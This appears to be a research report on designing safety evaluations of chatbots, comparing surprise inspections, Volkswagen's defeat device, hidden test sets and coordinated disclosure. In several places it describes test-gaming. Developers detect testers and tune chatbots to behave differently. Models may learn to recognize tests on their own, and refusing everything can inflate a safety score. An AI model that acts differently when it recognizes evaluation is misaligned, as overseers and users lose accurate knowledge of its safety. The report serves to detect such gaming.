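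All of these inspections were unannounced, so the study can't show whether they work better than announced ones. *Short-Notice and Unannounced Survey Methods* (Hinchcliff, Glennie and colleagues, 2017), a review for the Australian government's hospital safety commission, makes the same point. The inspection study is better evidence that people change their behavior once they realize an inspection has started. Similarly, if the group behind the self-harm rating spent four weeks testing by hand, an AI developer that spotted the group's accounts on the second day could make its chatbot more cautious for the rest of the test. The group could guard against this by asking the prompts in random order and comparing the early answers with the late ones.

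Medical inspections are an imperfect comparison because patients benefit when doctors are more careful during an inspection, while a stricter filter on the testers' accounts helps no other user.

### The Danish trial

Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, tested the effect of notice. They invited all 30 of Denmark's public hospitals and randomly assigned the 23 that took part, 12 to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones. Every hospital received a date for a meeting with the inspectors, and so expected the inspection in the two days before it. The inspectors came to the announced hospitals on those days and to the others about three months earlier.

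A nurse and a doctor spent two days at each hospital checking departments against 113 indicators, which produced 16,202 usable measurements. The researchers had expected 5 percent of measurements to fall short at hospitals given notice and 10 percent at those inspected without notice. The actual figures were 3.5 and 4.0 percent. The estimated difference was 0.6 percentage points more failures without notice, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 points fewer to 2.5 points more.

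That makes the expected five-point gap very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. If the failure rate rose by 2.5 points from a base of 3.5 percent, unannounced inspectors would find about 70 percent more failures. The interval may also be less reliable than it looks, because measurements from the same hospital were much more alike than the researchers had planned for (a correlation of 0.11 instead of 0.01), and 22 of the 100 repeated analyses used to calculate the interval produced no result.

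A bigger problem is that the hospitals had little to lose, because the researchers had agreed not to publish the results or let them affect accreditation. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that managers at the announced hospitals may therefore have done nothing to prepare, in which case the trial compared two groups of unprepared hospitals. They had heard rumors of such inaction but couldn't confirm them. A developer awaiting a public safety rating has far more reason to prepare, as did the Gujarat plants whose auditors reported to a regulator.

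The Danish and American results are compatible because the studies measured different things. The American study compared deaths in weeks with and without inspectors, while the Danish study compared checklist breaches in inspections with and without notice. In the American study, deaths fell while most of the inspected measures stayed the same, so a checklist can miss a change that matters to patients. A chatbot rating has the same weakness if it only checks whether each answer includes a crisis number.

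Smaller studies suggest that the value of surprise depends on what the inspector wants to know. In *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben, 2013), inspectors visited Dutch nursing homes first without notice and later with it. The unannounced visits gave a better picture of the care but did not reveal more or different risks. The announced visits were better for assessing how the homes were organized. The unannounced visit always came first, so the homes could have fixed problems before the second, which weakens the comparison. Hinchcliff and colleagues review an Australian trial with two days' notice, in which inspectors were more critical of clinical care than of administration. The reviewers thought the trial's design questionable and its sample too small.

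The same division makes sense for AI companies. An evaluator can test a public chatbot without warning, since nobody at the company needs to provide access or find records. An embedded evaluator who wants to see how the company handles reports of harm needs staff available and records ready.

### How much warning hospitals get

Regulators have reduced notice even though the evidence is thin. In the United States, some accreditors were emailing hospitals 15 to 60 minutes before inspectors arrived. In *Guidance on Unannounced Surveys, Blackout Dates, and Complaint Investigations*, Wright and Cooper (2023), officials at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, told the accreditors to stop, warning that even short notice lets a hospital temporarily change its staffing. They also objected to letting hospitals name dates on which they would rather not be inspected.

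A new rule will make these requirements more explicit from June 16, 2027. Accreditors will have to schedule inspections so that hospitals can't predict them, according to ACHC's *CMS Final Rule on Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026), a summary by one of the accreditors. CMS (2026) also says that accreditors will no longer be allowed to run mock inspections for their own clients before a first inspection or in the 12 months before a renewal. The ban on predictable timing is relevant to AI ratings published on a schedule, such as the AI Safety Index, because companies can guess roughly when the next round of grading will start.

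Since July 2023, Australia has compromised between announced and unannounced inspection by giving most hospitals 24 hours' notice, according to the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Short notice accreditation assessment* (2024). Remote hospitals with little public transport get 48 hours, and places that inspectors need permission to enter, such as prisons, get two to four weeks. A hospital may also rule out up to 20 business days in each three-year cycle if it can show that an inspection on those days would affect patients.

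The Australian rules separate consent to a visit from consent to being assessed. Inspectors must ask permission to enter and must leave if the hospital withdraws it, but the accreditor then picks another date and the hospital pays any costs. Hospitals also get five business days after the inspection to supply key information or arrange interviews that weren't possible at the time. This addresses the complaint that a surprise visit is unfair to an organization whose expert is away. An AI evaluator could similarly let developers send missing facts about settings or versions after the test.

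Most of the reasons for giving hospitals notice of inspections don't apply to a public chatbot. Testers can use it at any hour without needing access to restricted areas, and testing it doesn't take staff away from patients.

### How Volkswagen's cars recognized a test

Before a carmaker can sell a model in the United States, it has to show the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the exhaust meets legal limits. A laboratory runs the car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a published pattern of speeds, one version of which lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, explains that publishing the procedure lets independent laboratories test every car in the same way. Volkswagen was also able to use the published procedure to design software that detected when a car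 was being tested.

The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars tracked measurements such as time and distance traveled to detect when a car was being tested. During a test, it kept the emission controls fully on. Otherwise it turned some of them down, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Besides saving fuel, this spared the filter that traps soot, which, according to a complaint by New York's attorney general, would otherwise have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the law required 120,000. An AI developer faces a similar temptation to loosen a strict safety filter outside tests if it annoys ordinary users.

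In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), measured emissions from diesel cars in ordinary driving. They were not looking for cheating, but they found far higher emissions from the Volkswagens than the laboratory results implied. Volkswagen offered a recall that December as a remedy, but when California's regulator tested the updated cars the next spring, their emissions were still too high. According to jmason.ie's *How they did it* (2017), VW Passat firmware dated December 3, 2014 had in fact refined the detection of laboratory tests by adding the angle of the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is on a dynamometer.

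In September 2015, after regulators demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted that some of its cars had a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* later announced that the company had agreed to plead guilty to charges including conspiracy and obstruction of justice, and to pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

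Contag and colleagues then searched 926 versions of the engine software for the same trick and identified 406 potential cases. They also found that a Fiat model used a simple timer to detect when it was being tested.

A gap between laboratory and road emissions does not always prove deception. The University of Michigan LSA reported that after the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving, and about 90 percent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory. The carmakers had not hidden the software that reduced the emissions controls, and they argued that legal exemptions covered it, such as those for protecting the engine. Similarly, a chatbot doing worse on reworded prompts does not always prove deception.

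The EPA responded by making its tests less predictable. It wrote to carmakers that it would add tests designed to find defeat-device software, as Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reported, and it declined to say what they would be. It also kept the published test. The European Union added a compulsory road test for new models from September 2017. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) gave outside testers a seven-step method for detecting suspicious changes by testing the vehicle, without needing its code.

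The lesson about using a second, unpredictable test carries over well to AI. Three other features of the case don't:

- Researchers could obtain copies of Volkswagen's engine software and take it apart. The filters around ChatGPT or Claude run on the company's own servers, so an outsider usually has only the answers to go on.
- Volkswagen needed a recall to change cars it had already sold, and the old software remained as evidence. A developer can change a chatbot within hours and remove any special treatment before an investigation starts.
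- American law defines a "defeat device" and requires carmakers to describe and justify any part that adjusts the emission controls, as Volkswagen's plea agreement with the Department of Justice explains. No equivalent rule makes AI developers declare that a product behaves differently under test. A rule that copied the car law might also miss models that learned to recognize tests without anyone programming them to.

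### Surprise inspections at work

The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 makes it a crime for anyone, including an inspector, to give advance notice of a workplace inspection without authorization. The penalty is a fine of up to $1,000, up to six months in prison, or both.

Federal regulations allow notice in four situations: when workers appear to be in imminent danger and notice would let the employer remove the danger sooner, when the inspection has to take place after hours or needs special preparation, when particular people must be there, and when the local director decides that notice would make the inspection more thorough. The employer normally gets no more than 24 hours' notice. Only the exception for danger obviously applies to testing a public chatbot. If the self-harm group found that a product was giving detailed methods to anyone who asked, it would have good reason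 to tell the developer before finishing the test.

In Marshall v. Barlow's (1978), the Supreme Court held that government inspectors need a warrant to enter the non-public parts of a business without the owner's consent. They can get the warrant without telling the owner first, and they don't have to suspect a particular violation. The Court added that inspectors need no warrant to observe what any member of the public can see. The case limits the government, so it doesn't settle what a charity may do, but its distinction between public and non-public areas is a sensible one to apply to a public chatbot and a developer's private systems.

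### Shopping anonymously and testing by a published protocol

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit, buys the cars and other products it rates at ordinary retail prices, and its shoppers don't reveal whom they work for. The secrecy can end once they have bought a toaster, but a chatbot's developer sees every prompt and can change the product after the sale, so its testers have to stay unidentified until they have collected their last answer.

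Some carmakers can now change a car's performance remotely after it has been tested. In May 2018, Consumer Reports declined to recommend the Tesla Model 3 because it needed 152 feet to stop from 60 miles an hour. Within about ten days, Tesla had sent out a software update over the internet, and in a new test the car stopped in 133 feet. Owners got the update, so the new result applied to their cars too. Tesla did not need advance notice of the test to make this repair, because it could respond to the published result.

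Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe up to five stars for safety, tells carmakers in advance how it will test their cars. It publishes detailed test protocols, and carmakers design their cars to do well on them. Carmakers can also pay to have a model tested, but Euro NCAP chooses which cars to test. It generally buys them anonymously from dealers if the model is already on sale, and otherwise selects them from the manufacturer's production.

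Publishing the protocol works for crash tests because a carmaker can't easily fake a strong frame, and a frame that survives the test will protect people in similar crashes. Even so, carmakers sometimes improve only what the test measures. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American crash-testing body, began testing cars by crashing the front corner on the driver's side into a barrier. Four years later, it ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned good ratings on the driver's side, and only one did well enough for a good rating.

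Euro NCAP's pedestrian tests include a check that AI evaluators could adapt. The carmaker predicts how badly a head would be injured at each point on a grid across the front of the car. Euro NCAP then tests a random sample of points and adjusts the carmaker's whole score by the ratio of the measured results to the predicted ones. An AI developer could similarly submit its pass rates for a long list of subjects, and an evaluator could then test a random selection of them. If the developer claimed 98 percent on those subjects and the evaluator measured 93, the evaluator would cut the overall claimed score by about 5 percent. This would work only if the developer couldn't recognize the evaluator's prompts.

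| Scheme | What is public beforehand | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| US hospital accreditation | The standards | The date |
| Australian hospital accreditation | The standards | The date, until a day or two before in most cases |
| US workplace inspection | The safety rules | The date, with four exceptions |
| Consumer Reports | General testing methods | Which item it will buy, and who is buying |
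| Euro NCAP | The full test protocol | Which car it will choose |

Under all five schemes, companies know the standard they must meet but not everything that would help them prepare specially for a test. Hiding the date or the account may not be enough when testing a chatbot, because a developer that knows the exact prompts can fix the responses to those prompts alone. A nurse who knows the hand-washing rule, by comparison, still has to wash their hands to pass.

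## Sharing practice items and keeping test items hidden

An evaluator that wants to help developers prepare can write two sets of questions, share one as practice items, and base the published score on the other, which it keeps hidden.

### What practice items do

Practice items show developers what the evaluator is measuring. If the group behind the self-harm rating announced only that a chatbot must "respond safely" when a user hints at despair, one developer might think the chatbot should refuse to answer, and another that it should give a crisis number. Fifty graded examples would clarify the requirement faster than a longer definition.

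Sharing practice items also lets outsiders find faulty questions, which even experts sometimes write. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the FrontierMath mathematics test, fixed errors in 42 percent of the test's problems. Only 12 of the 338 problems are now public, so outsiders have little to check. In a safety test, a developer's clinicians might notice that a prompt about a drug dose has an innocent reading that the scorers missed.

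Small developers probably gain the most from shared practice items. A large company can pay people to write thousands of test prompts, while a startup may have no other way to find out how its chatbot handles such prompts.

A developer given practice items may improve its system's score on them without making the system safer more generally. It might train its model on the items or, as *What information should AI evaluators share?* from Canada's industry department (ISED) warns, use them to generate similar training material. The paper concludes that evaluators must withhold a large proportion of their questions to reduce this risk substantially, and that they still disagree about how much. Even without training, if engineers adjust a chatbot's filters, rerun the practice items and keep the version that scores best, they will fit the chatbot to the quirks of those prompts over many rounds.

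Developers can also train a model on test questions by accident, because they collect training data from the web, where some questions have been published. Researchers call this contamination. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, notes that evaluators can reduce the risk by keeping questions or answers private.

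### AILuminate, step by step

MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks with companies and academics, uses both practice items and hidden test items in its safety test, AILuminate. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which sends a chatbot single prompts, with no follow-up questions, in 12 hazard categories. Five are physical: suicide and self-harm, violent crimes, sex crimes, child sexual exploitation, and weapons that kill indiscriminately. Five are nonphysical: hate, defamation, nonviolent crimes, invasion of privacy, and intellectual property violations. The other two, sexual content and specialized advice on subjects such as medicine and law, depend on the context.

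Three suppliers wrote most of the prompts. Half are written as if by a user who asks outright for something harmful, and half as if by one who knows a little about safeguards and might, for example, claim to be a safety researcher. None are written as if by an expert attacker. MLCommons then drew a practice set and a hidden set at random from the same pool, each with 12,000 prompts, 1,000 per category. Anyone can download a tenth of the practice set, and developers can request the rest.

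MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists four ways to run the test.

| Test | Prompts | What scores the answers | Can the developer publish the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, public | A publicly available model | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000, under license | A publicly available model | No |
| Online practice | 12,000, under license | MLCommons' private scoring models | No |
| Official | 12,000, confidential | MLCommons' private scoring models | Yes |

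The benchmark uses private scoring models to check whether each answer violates its rules. Ghosh and colleagues explain that a developer who had these models could use them to block every answer they would mark as a violation, and get a perfect score with a chatbot that was still not perfectly safe.

Most grades depend on the ratio between a chatbot's share of violating answers and that of a reference system. To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their two scores.

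| Grade | Rule | Violations allowed if the reference has 2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1 percent violations, whatever the reference | Up to 0.1 percent |
| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or less | Up to 1 percent |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 | Between 1 and 3 percent |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 to just under 3 | From 3 to just under 6 percent |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more | 6 percent or more |

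A chatbot's grade can therefore fall even if the chatbot hasn't changed. A chatbot with a 2.5 percent violation rate earns a Good when the reference rate is 2 percent, but only a Fair once the reference improves to 1.5 percent. The scoring models also flag many harmless answers as violations, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting margin of error can span several grades. AILuminate doesn't measure usefulness, so a chatbot that refused everything would score very well.

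In 2025, MLCommons announced a policy meant to balance giving developers a practice test and advance warning against the need to test new systems promptly. Developers can also keep their grades out of the public report. The French-language results page of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives grades for three systems and lists three more, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, under "Opt Out". Their developers had either prohibited benchmarking or asked for the results to be left out. Naming these systems is better than omitting them, but a French school comparing chatbots still gets grades for only three of the six.

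Under MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*, developers may publish only official grades, not practice results. This stops a company from training on the practice set and advertising the result. After an official test, the developer gets a grade report but no list of the prompts its system failed. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, a developer whose official grade differs greatly from its practice grade can ask the organization to help work out why.

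The advice on using practice items is less clear. MLCommons tells developers not to train on them, yet it offers the offline practice test for "iterative in-house alignment", which means repeatedly adjusting a chatbot to do better on the benchmark. A developer could reasonably be unsure which adjustments count as training. Ghosh and colleagues give a broader rule against techniques that raise the score without making the system correspondingly safer, such as tuning a chatbot to selectively refuse the benchmark's topics. Developers that break the integrity rules, even by accident, risk a permanent ban.

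Testing at this scale also requires the developers' cooperation. MLCommons (2026) says that thousands of harmful prompts sent through an ordinary API account would trigger abuse detection systems, so it arranges approved channels with the companies. This avoids suspended accounts and disputes over terms of service. But the company then knows that every prompt sent through the channel is a test, and could use a more cautious chatbot to answer them. MLCommons forbids developers to advertise results for a system that differs from the one tested, and testing through a few undisclosed accounts could help check that developers comply.

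### Holdouts at SecureBio and FrontierMath

SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, keeps holdout sets that it never shares outside the organization, and regularly compares models' results on them with their results on its other tasks. When it runs private tests for developers, SecureBio withholds the solutions and reports only overall scores, so that a company can't tell which tasks its model failed. Its contracts forbid training on any part of the tests. It also adds canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that make leaked tasks easier to find.

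Withholding solutions works for biology and mathematics tests because the answers are hard to work out. It does little for a self-harm test, because a developer who has seen a prompt that hints at despair can easily write a good reply. The group therefore has to keep the prompts themselves secret.

FrontierMath shows what can go wrong when one developer gets special access. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 core problems. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 whose solutions it would not receive. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed permission from OpenAI to reveal the company's involvement. OpenAI gave it only shortly before announcing o3, a model that set a record on the test.

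Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the arrangement. Most had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. In a reply to the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu admitted that openness with contributors should have been a condition of the deal. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. OpenAI said it had not used them to guide o3's development.

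That may well be true, but outsiders couldn't check it. Epoch AI was still finishing the 50-problem set when it published its explanation, and even with all 50 problems it could detect only a large effect. If a model's true success rate were 25 percent on both the 50 problems and the other 250, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 points between its two scores.

OpenAI's rivals could also have complained that they had no such access. If every developer had received the same problems, the scores might have been inflated, but the ranking would have been fairer. Epoch AI has since adopted the principle of equal access for a newer collection of unsolved problems. Its *FrontierMath* page for that collection offers the solution-checking programs for a fee, on uniform terms and without exclusive access.

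### NIST's blind-data program

In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in which developers volunteer models for testing on data they can't see. Data providers contribute an original dataset and a task and learn how leading models perform on it, while model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others (NIST, 2026). NIST publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty.

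The program started with three tasks and results from one model. NIST's *FAQs* list the tasks as quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos, so AITE can't yet help a parent choose a chatbot. Its design could still suit a safety test, particularly if the developer hands over a copy of the model to run inside NIST's protected environment, because the test questions then never have to reach the developer's computers. But participation is voluntary, so a company with a weak model can stay out.

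### Comparing practice and hidden scores

Suppose the self-harm group writes 2,000 prompts and splits them at random into 1,000 practice items and 1,000 hidden ones. It sends the practice items to all five developers. Three months later, one chatbot fails on 2 percent of the practice items and 5 percent of the hidden ones.

The difference is 3 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance, is

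√(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 0.008,

or about 0.8 points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 4.6 points. If the chatbot really handled both sets equally well, a gap this large in either direction would appear about once in 4,000 tests. The developer has very probably fitted its chatbot to the practice items, deliberately or not, and the group should publish 5 percent as the score.

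With only 100 prompts in each set, the same percentages would mean two failures against five. The standard error of the difference would be 2.6 points, too large for the group to draw a conclusion. Using similar prompts also reduces precision. AILuminate's suppliers could write some prompts as variants of a single original. If the group's 1,000 prompts were ten variants each of 100 originals, and a chatbot always failed either all ten variants of an original or none of them, the test would be no more precise than one with 100 prompts.

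An evaluator that makes many comparisons will also find some gaps by chance. Five chatbots and 12 hazard categories make 60 comparisons, and about three of them would pass the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance even if no developer had prepared narrowly.

The practice and hidden sets have to be equally hard. If volunteers wrote blunt practice items and clinicians wrote subtler hidden ones, a chatbot that had never seen either set might fail 2 percent of the practice items and 5 percent of the hidden ones, and the group would wrongly accuse its developer. Splitting one pool of prompts at random leaves only chance differences in difficulty, and giving each set the same number of prompts on each subject reduces those. The group could also run both sets on every chatbot before sharing anything. If the failure rate was already one percentage point higher on the hidden set,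 the group would subtract that point from any later gap. However, the developers' systems would then have already received the hidden prompts once.

Random splitting puts prompts from the same writers in both sets, so a filter trained to recognize their style would catch practice and hidden prompts alike. Both failure rates would fall to 2 percent, closing the gap between them, but people who write differently would be no safer. To detect this, the group needs a third set from other writers, ideally people who know how teenagers in distress type.

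### What happened with GSM1k

An early use of this method tested models on arithmetic. GSM8k, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems, and by 2024 the best models were answering more than 95 percent correctly. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the models could do the arithmetic or had partly memorized the problems. Because GSM8k was already public, the researchers couldn't split it into shared and hidden items. Instead, they commissioned 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k, from human writers who used no AI, and kept them hidden.

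The researchers put much of their effort into making the new problem set as hard as GSM8k. They matched the number of steps per problem and the size of the answers. When they showed people four GSM8k problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. Other volunteers solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. Two models released before GSM8k also scored about the same on both sets.

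Some models did up to 8 percent worse on the new problems. Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi and of Mistral's models scored lower. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests memorization, though the relationship was only moderate. Phi-2, whose score dropped by 6 percent, still solved more than half of the new problems.

The most advanced models showed little or no gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models had learned to reason well enough to solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones. They point out that Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and that the company is unlikely to have kept the problems out of only that model's training data. Safe behavior may not carry over to new test items in the same way, because how a chatbot responds to an unfamiliar hint of despair depends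 partly on what its developer chose to train.

The models in that study date from 2024, and developers have since replaced them. Newer figures are about how long tests stay useful. MLCommons reports that BenchRisk, a framework of 57 ways a benchmark can fail, gave 26 benchmarks a median longevity score of 5 out of 100. AILuminate scored 75. MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent, but *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) explains that it grew out of problems found while building AILuminate and its predecessor. The other benchmarks' low scores are more informative than AILuminate's high one, because AILuminate's builders helped write the checklist.

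### How hidden items leak

A hidden prompt is no longer fully hidden once an evaluator uses it, because the developer of a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude receives every prompt and may store it. The developer could then train on the prompts without intending to cheat. For example, engineers might collect a month of conversations about self-harm to improve the chatbot. The group's 1,000 prompts would be among them, so the next version would have practiced on the hidden set.

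Zhang and colleagues faced this problem because they had to send GSM1k to commercial models. They believed companies typically don't train on such data, but kept a few extra problems out of the set in case they were wrong. An evaluator can take three stronger precautions.

**No-retention agreements.** The developer promises to delete the prompts after answering them, or at least not to train on them. This costs the evaluator little money, but the evaluator must contact the developer, which gives advance notice and identifies the testing account. The evaluator usually can't verify deletion. The questionnaire on possible failures that Ghosh and colleagues published with AILuminate includes a more thorough check, which is to confirm with the developer's engineering staff that they won't record the prompts. Deletion also leaves the developer without a record for investigating a failure later.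 A written promise with a penalty is better than a verbal one like OpenAI's over FrontierMath.

**Rotation.** The evaluator regularly retires old prompts and adds new ones. AILuminate has reserve prompts for this purpose, and MLCommons is building a system that will retire a prompt when it no longer separates safer chatbots from less safe ones. The system borrows from item response theory, the statistical method behind exams such as the SAT, which estimates how hard each question is and how well it distinguishes between test takers. An evaluator can also detect leaks by adding new prompts alongside old ones. If a chatbot does much better on the old prompts, they have probably leaked.

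Rotating the prompts requires a steady supply of writers, and scores from different years are comparable only if the new prompts are as hard as the old ones. MLCommons plans to recruit volunteers from its member organizations and the public. AI companies' employees already help develop the benchmark, so MLCommons will need to ensure that nobody writes hidden prompts that are later used to test their own employer's systems.

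Under **first-use-only scoring**, the evaluator counts a prompt only the first time it sends it to a given developer. This protects best against leaks but costs the most. Zhang and colleagues started with 2,108 draft problems and kept 1,205. At that rate, the self-harm group would need about 1,750 drafts for each round of 1,000 prompts, and about 10,500 for two rounds a year over three years. It could recover some of the cost by using each round's prompts as practice items in the next. Software can produce new questions more cheaply by changing the numbers in a template, but Zhang and colleagues note that this covers only a tiny part of the possible problems. Changing the name or age in a self-harm prompt would have the same limitation.

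First-use-only scoring doesn't stop a developer from recognizing the prompts as a test while they arrive. It only prevents preparation based on earlier rounds.

### The objection that nobody can check a secret test

Scientists normally publish enough for others to repeat their work. With a hidden test, readers can't check whether the prompts were fair, and a developer with a bad grade can't point to a faulty question. The FrontierMath corrections strengthen this objection, because Epoch AI fixed errors in 42 percent of the problems 19 months after announcing the benchmark.

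If the practice items come from the same random draw as the hidden ones, outsiders can use them to estimate how many hidden items are faulty. Suppose outsiders check 100 of the group's practice items and find 8 faulty. The share of faulty items in the whole pool is then probably between 4 and 15 percent, and readers can discount small differences between chatbots' scores accordingly. This wouldn't work if the group had picked its best items to share.

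MLCommons replies that a benchmark's methods can be open even when its prompts are private. It plans to record who wrote each prompt, when, by what method and why the benchmark includes it. ISED recommends that evaluators who withhold sensitive questions explain how they created and validated them, and perhaps publish artificial examples. It also suggests different levels of disclosure for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for developers. A trusted body could check the hidden prompts and the scoring, which readers can't do from a description of the method alone. Readers would still have to trust that body, and giving more people access makes a leak more likely.

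Delayed publication lets everyone eventually check the test items. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95 percent on it. The self-harm group could publish each set after retiring it, leaving out prompts that would help someone find a method. Before the test, it could also post a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file of prompts. An auditor who later received the complete file could recompute the hash and confirm that nobody had changed the prompts after seeing the scores.

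Developers will often want to see their failures sooner than that. If a chatbot fails on 80 of the 1,000 hidden prompts and the group sends the transcripts to its developer, those 80 are no longer hidden. Replacing only those prompts would make the next test too easy, because the chatbot has already passed the other 920. If it answered those the same way again and failed on 8 percent of the 80 replacements, its failure rate would appear to drop from 8 percent to below 1 percent even though it had not improved. The group would need a new random set for the next round.

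## Reporting flaws to the developer before publication

An evaluator that shows a developer transcripts of failed tests before publication has to decide how long to wait for a response. Computer security researchers have faced the same decision for decades. Many use coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately to the company that makes the software and publish it after a fix or a deadline.

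### Deadlines in computer security

The researcher first sends the company a private technical report that explains the flaw and how to reproduce it. The company acknowledges the report, confirms the flaw and writes a fix, which it sends to users as an update. The researcher then publishes the details so that other people can check the fix and look for similar flaws. If the company has not released a fix by the date given in the first report, the researcher publishes anyway.

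Project Zero, a Google team that searches for serious flaws in widely used software, recently shortened its deadlines. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on November 13 that the team would publish each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the company had fixed it. From February 2, 2027, the team will wait only 60 days, and from January 3, 2028, only 30. Project Zero may publish sooner if the company asks it to or if others have already revealed the details. A separate Google policy sets a seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already using. In rare cases the team allows more time, as when it kept Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in computer processors, private for 216 days.

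Under the previous rule, a company that fixed a flaw within 90 days got another 30 days for users to install the update. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a flaw fixed on day 47, which the team would publish on day 77. A flaw fixed on day 83 would appear on day 113. Under the new rule, the team would publish both flaws on day 90. Because the date no longer depends on the fix, the team and the company don't have to agree on whether the fix is complete.

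For more than a decade, Project Zero's researchers let companies choose the publication date. They adopted deadlines because many fixes took over six months and some flaws were never fixed (Google Project Zero, 2019, last updated July 2025). A company has little reason to hurry if it assumes that only the researcher knows about a flaw, but attackers often find the same flaws independently.

By July 2025, companies had fixed 95.5 percent of 2,131 flaws within Project Zero's deadlines. One company responded 40 percent faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Project Zero credits the deadlines for these improvements, though the companies may have had other reasons to improve.

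Flaws counted as fixed "in time" include those fixed during a 14-day grace period, which the new policy abolishes. Of the 1,927 flaws covered since the grace period began in 2015, companies fixed 238 during the extra 14 days and had still not fixed 60 when those days ended. If companies had worked no faster without the grace period, Project Zero would have published 298 flaws, about 15 percent, before a fix was ready.

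Silvanovich attributes the shorter deadline to AI. Language models help attackers find flaws sooner and work out which flaws an update fixes. They also help Project Zero, which now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year. That is too many to negotiate over individually. Companies that the team consulted warned that shortening the deadline suddenly would expose users. They also feared that engineers would neglect more severe flaws that had no deadline, and that companies unable to meet the new deadline would stop trying. Project Zero therefore chose to shorten the deadline in stages.

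### How far the procedure suits AI

Secrecy protects software users because an attacker has to learn about a flaw before exploiting it. But a chatbot that gives a despairing teenager a method of suicide causes harm without an attacker. Secrecy doesn't protect the next teenager, who will ask a similar question without having read any report. Publishing the failure might help, because parents could choose another product. Failures in ordinary use therefore resemble flaws that attackers are already exploiting, for which Google allows developers only seven days before disclosure.

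Google Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed software flaw gives attackers little help, since the flaw is usually only one part of an attack and the rest takes skill to build. A jailbreak that works reliably may need no further work, because anyone can paste it into a chatbot. An AI evaluator thus has a stronger reason than Project Zero to withhold a jailbreak's exact wording for a while.

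Waiting for a complete fix makes less sense for AI than for ordinary software. A software company can usually remove a flaw by correcting the faulty code, but a chatbot's developer might reduce a failure rate from 8 percent to 3 percent, perhaps while making the chatbot refuse more harmless questions, and never reach zero. If the evaluator had promised to wait for a fix, the two sides could argue indefinitely about whether 3 percent was good enough. Project Zero had similar arguments over code that outsiders can't inspect, and outsiders testing the filters around ChatGPT can't inspect those either.

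Sometimes the developer denies that there is a flaw. Under its earlier rules, Project Zero published the details of a flaw once the company declined to fix it, reasoning that a problem the company didn't treat as a vulnerability needed no secrecy. An evaluator could apply that reasoning to a disputed answer, because a developer that says its chatbot responded as intended can't also ask for months to repair the response.

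Longpre and Appel (2025) point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a weakness in one AI system is often present in similar systems. An evaluator that published a jailbreak as soon as one developer had blocked it could expose users of the other four chatbots in the self-harm rating. The evaluator should first try the jailbreak on those chatbots and give every affected developer the same deadline.

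Publishing an overall rating helps misusers much less than publishing a jailbreak. A reader who learns that a chatbot failed on 8 percent of 1,000 prompts doesn't learn which prompts. A table of scores shows which chatbot is weakest, and someone looking for a method might start there, but that person could try all five chatbots in a few minutes. Parents gain more from the table because they can't easily repeat the whole test.

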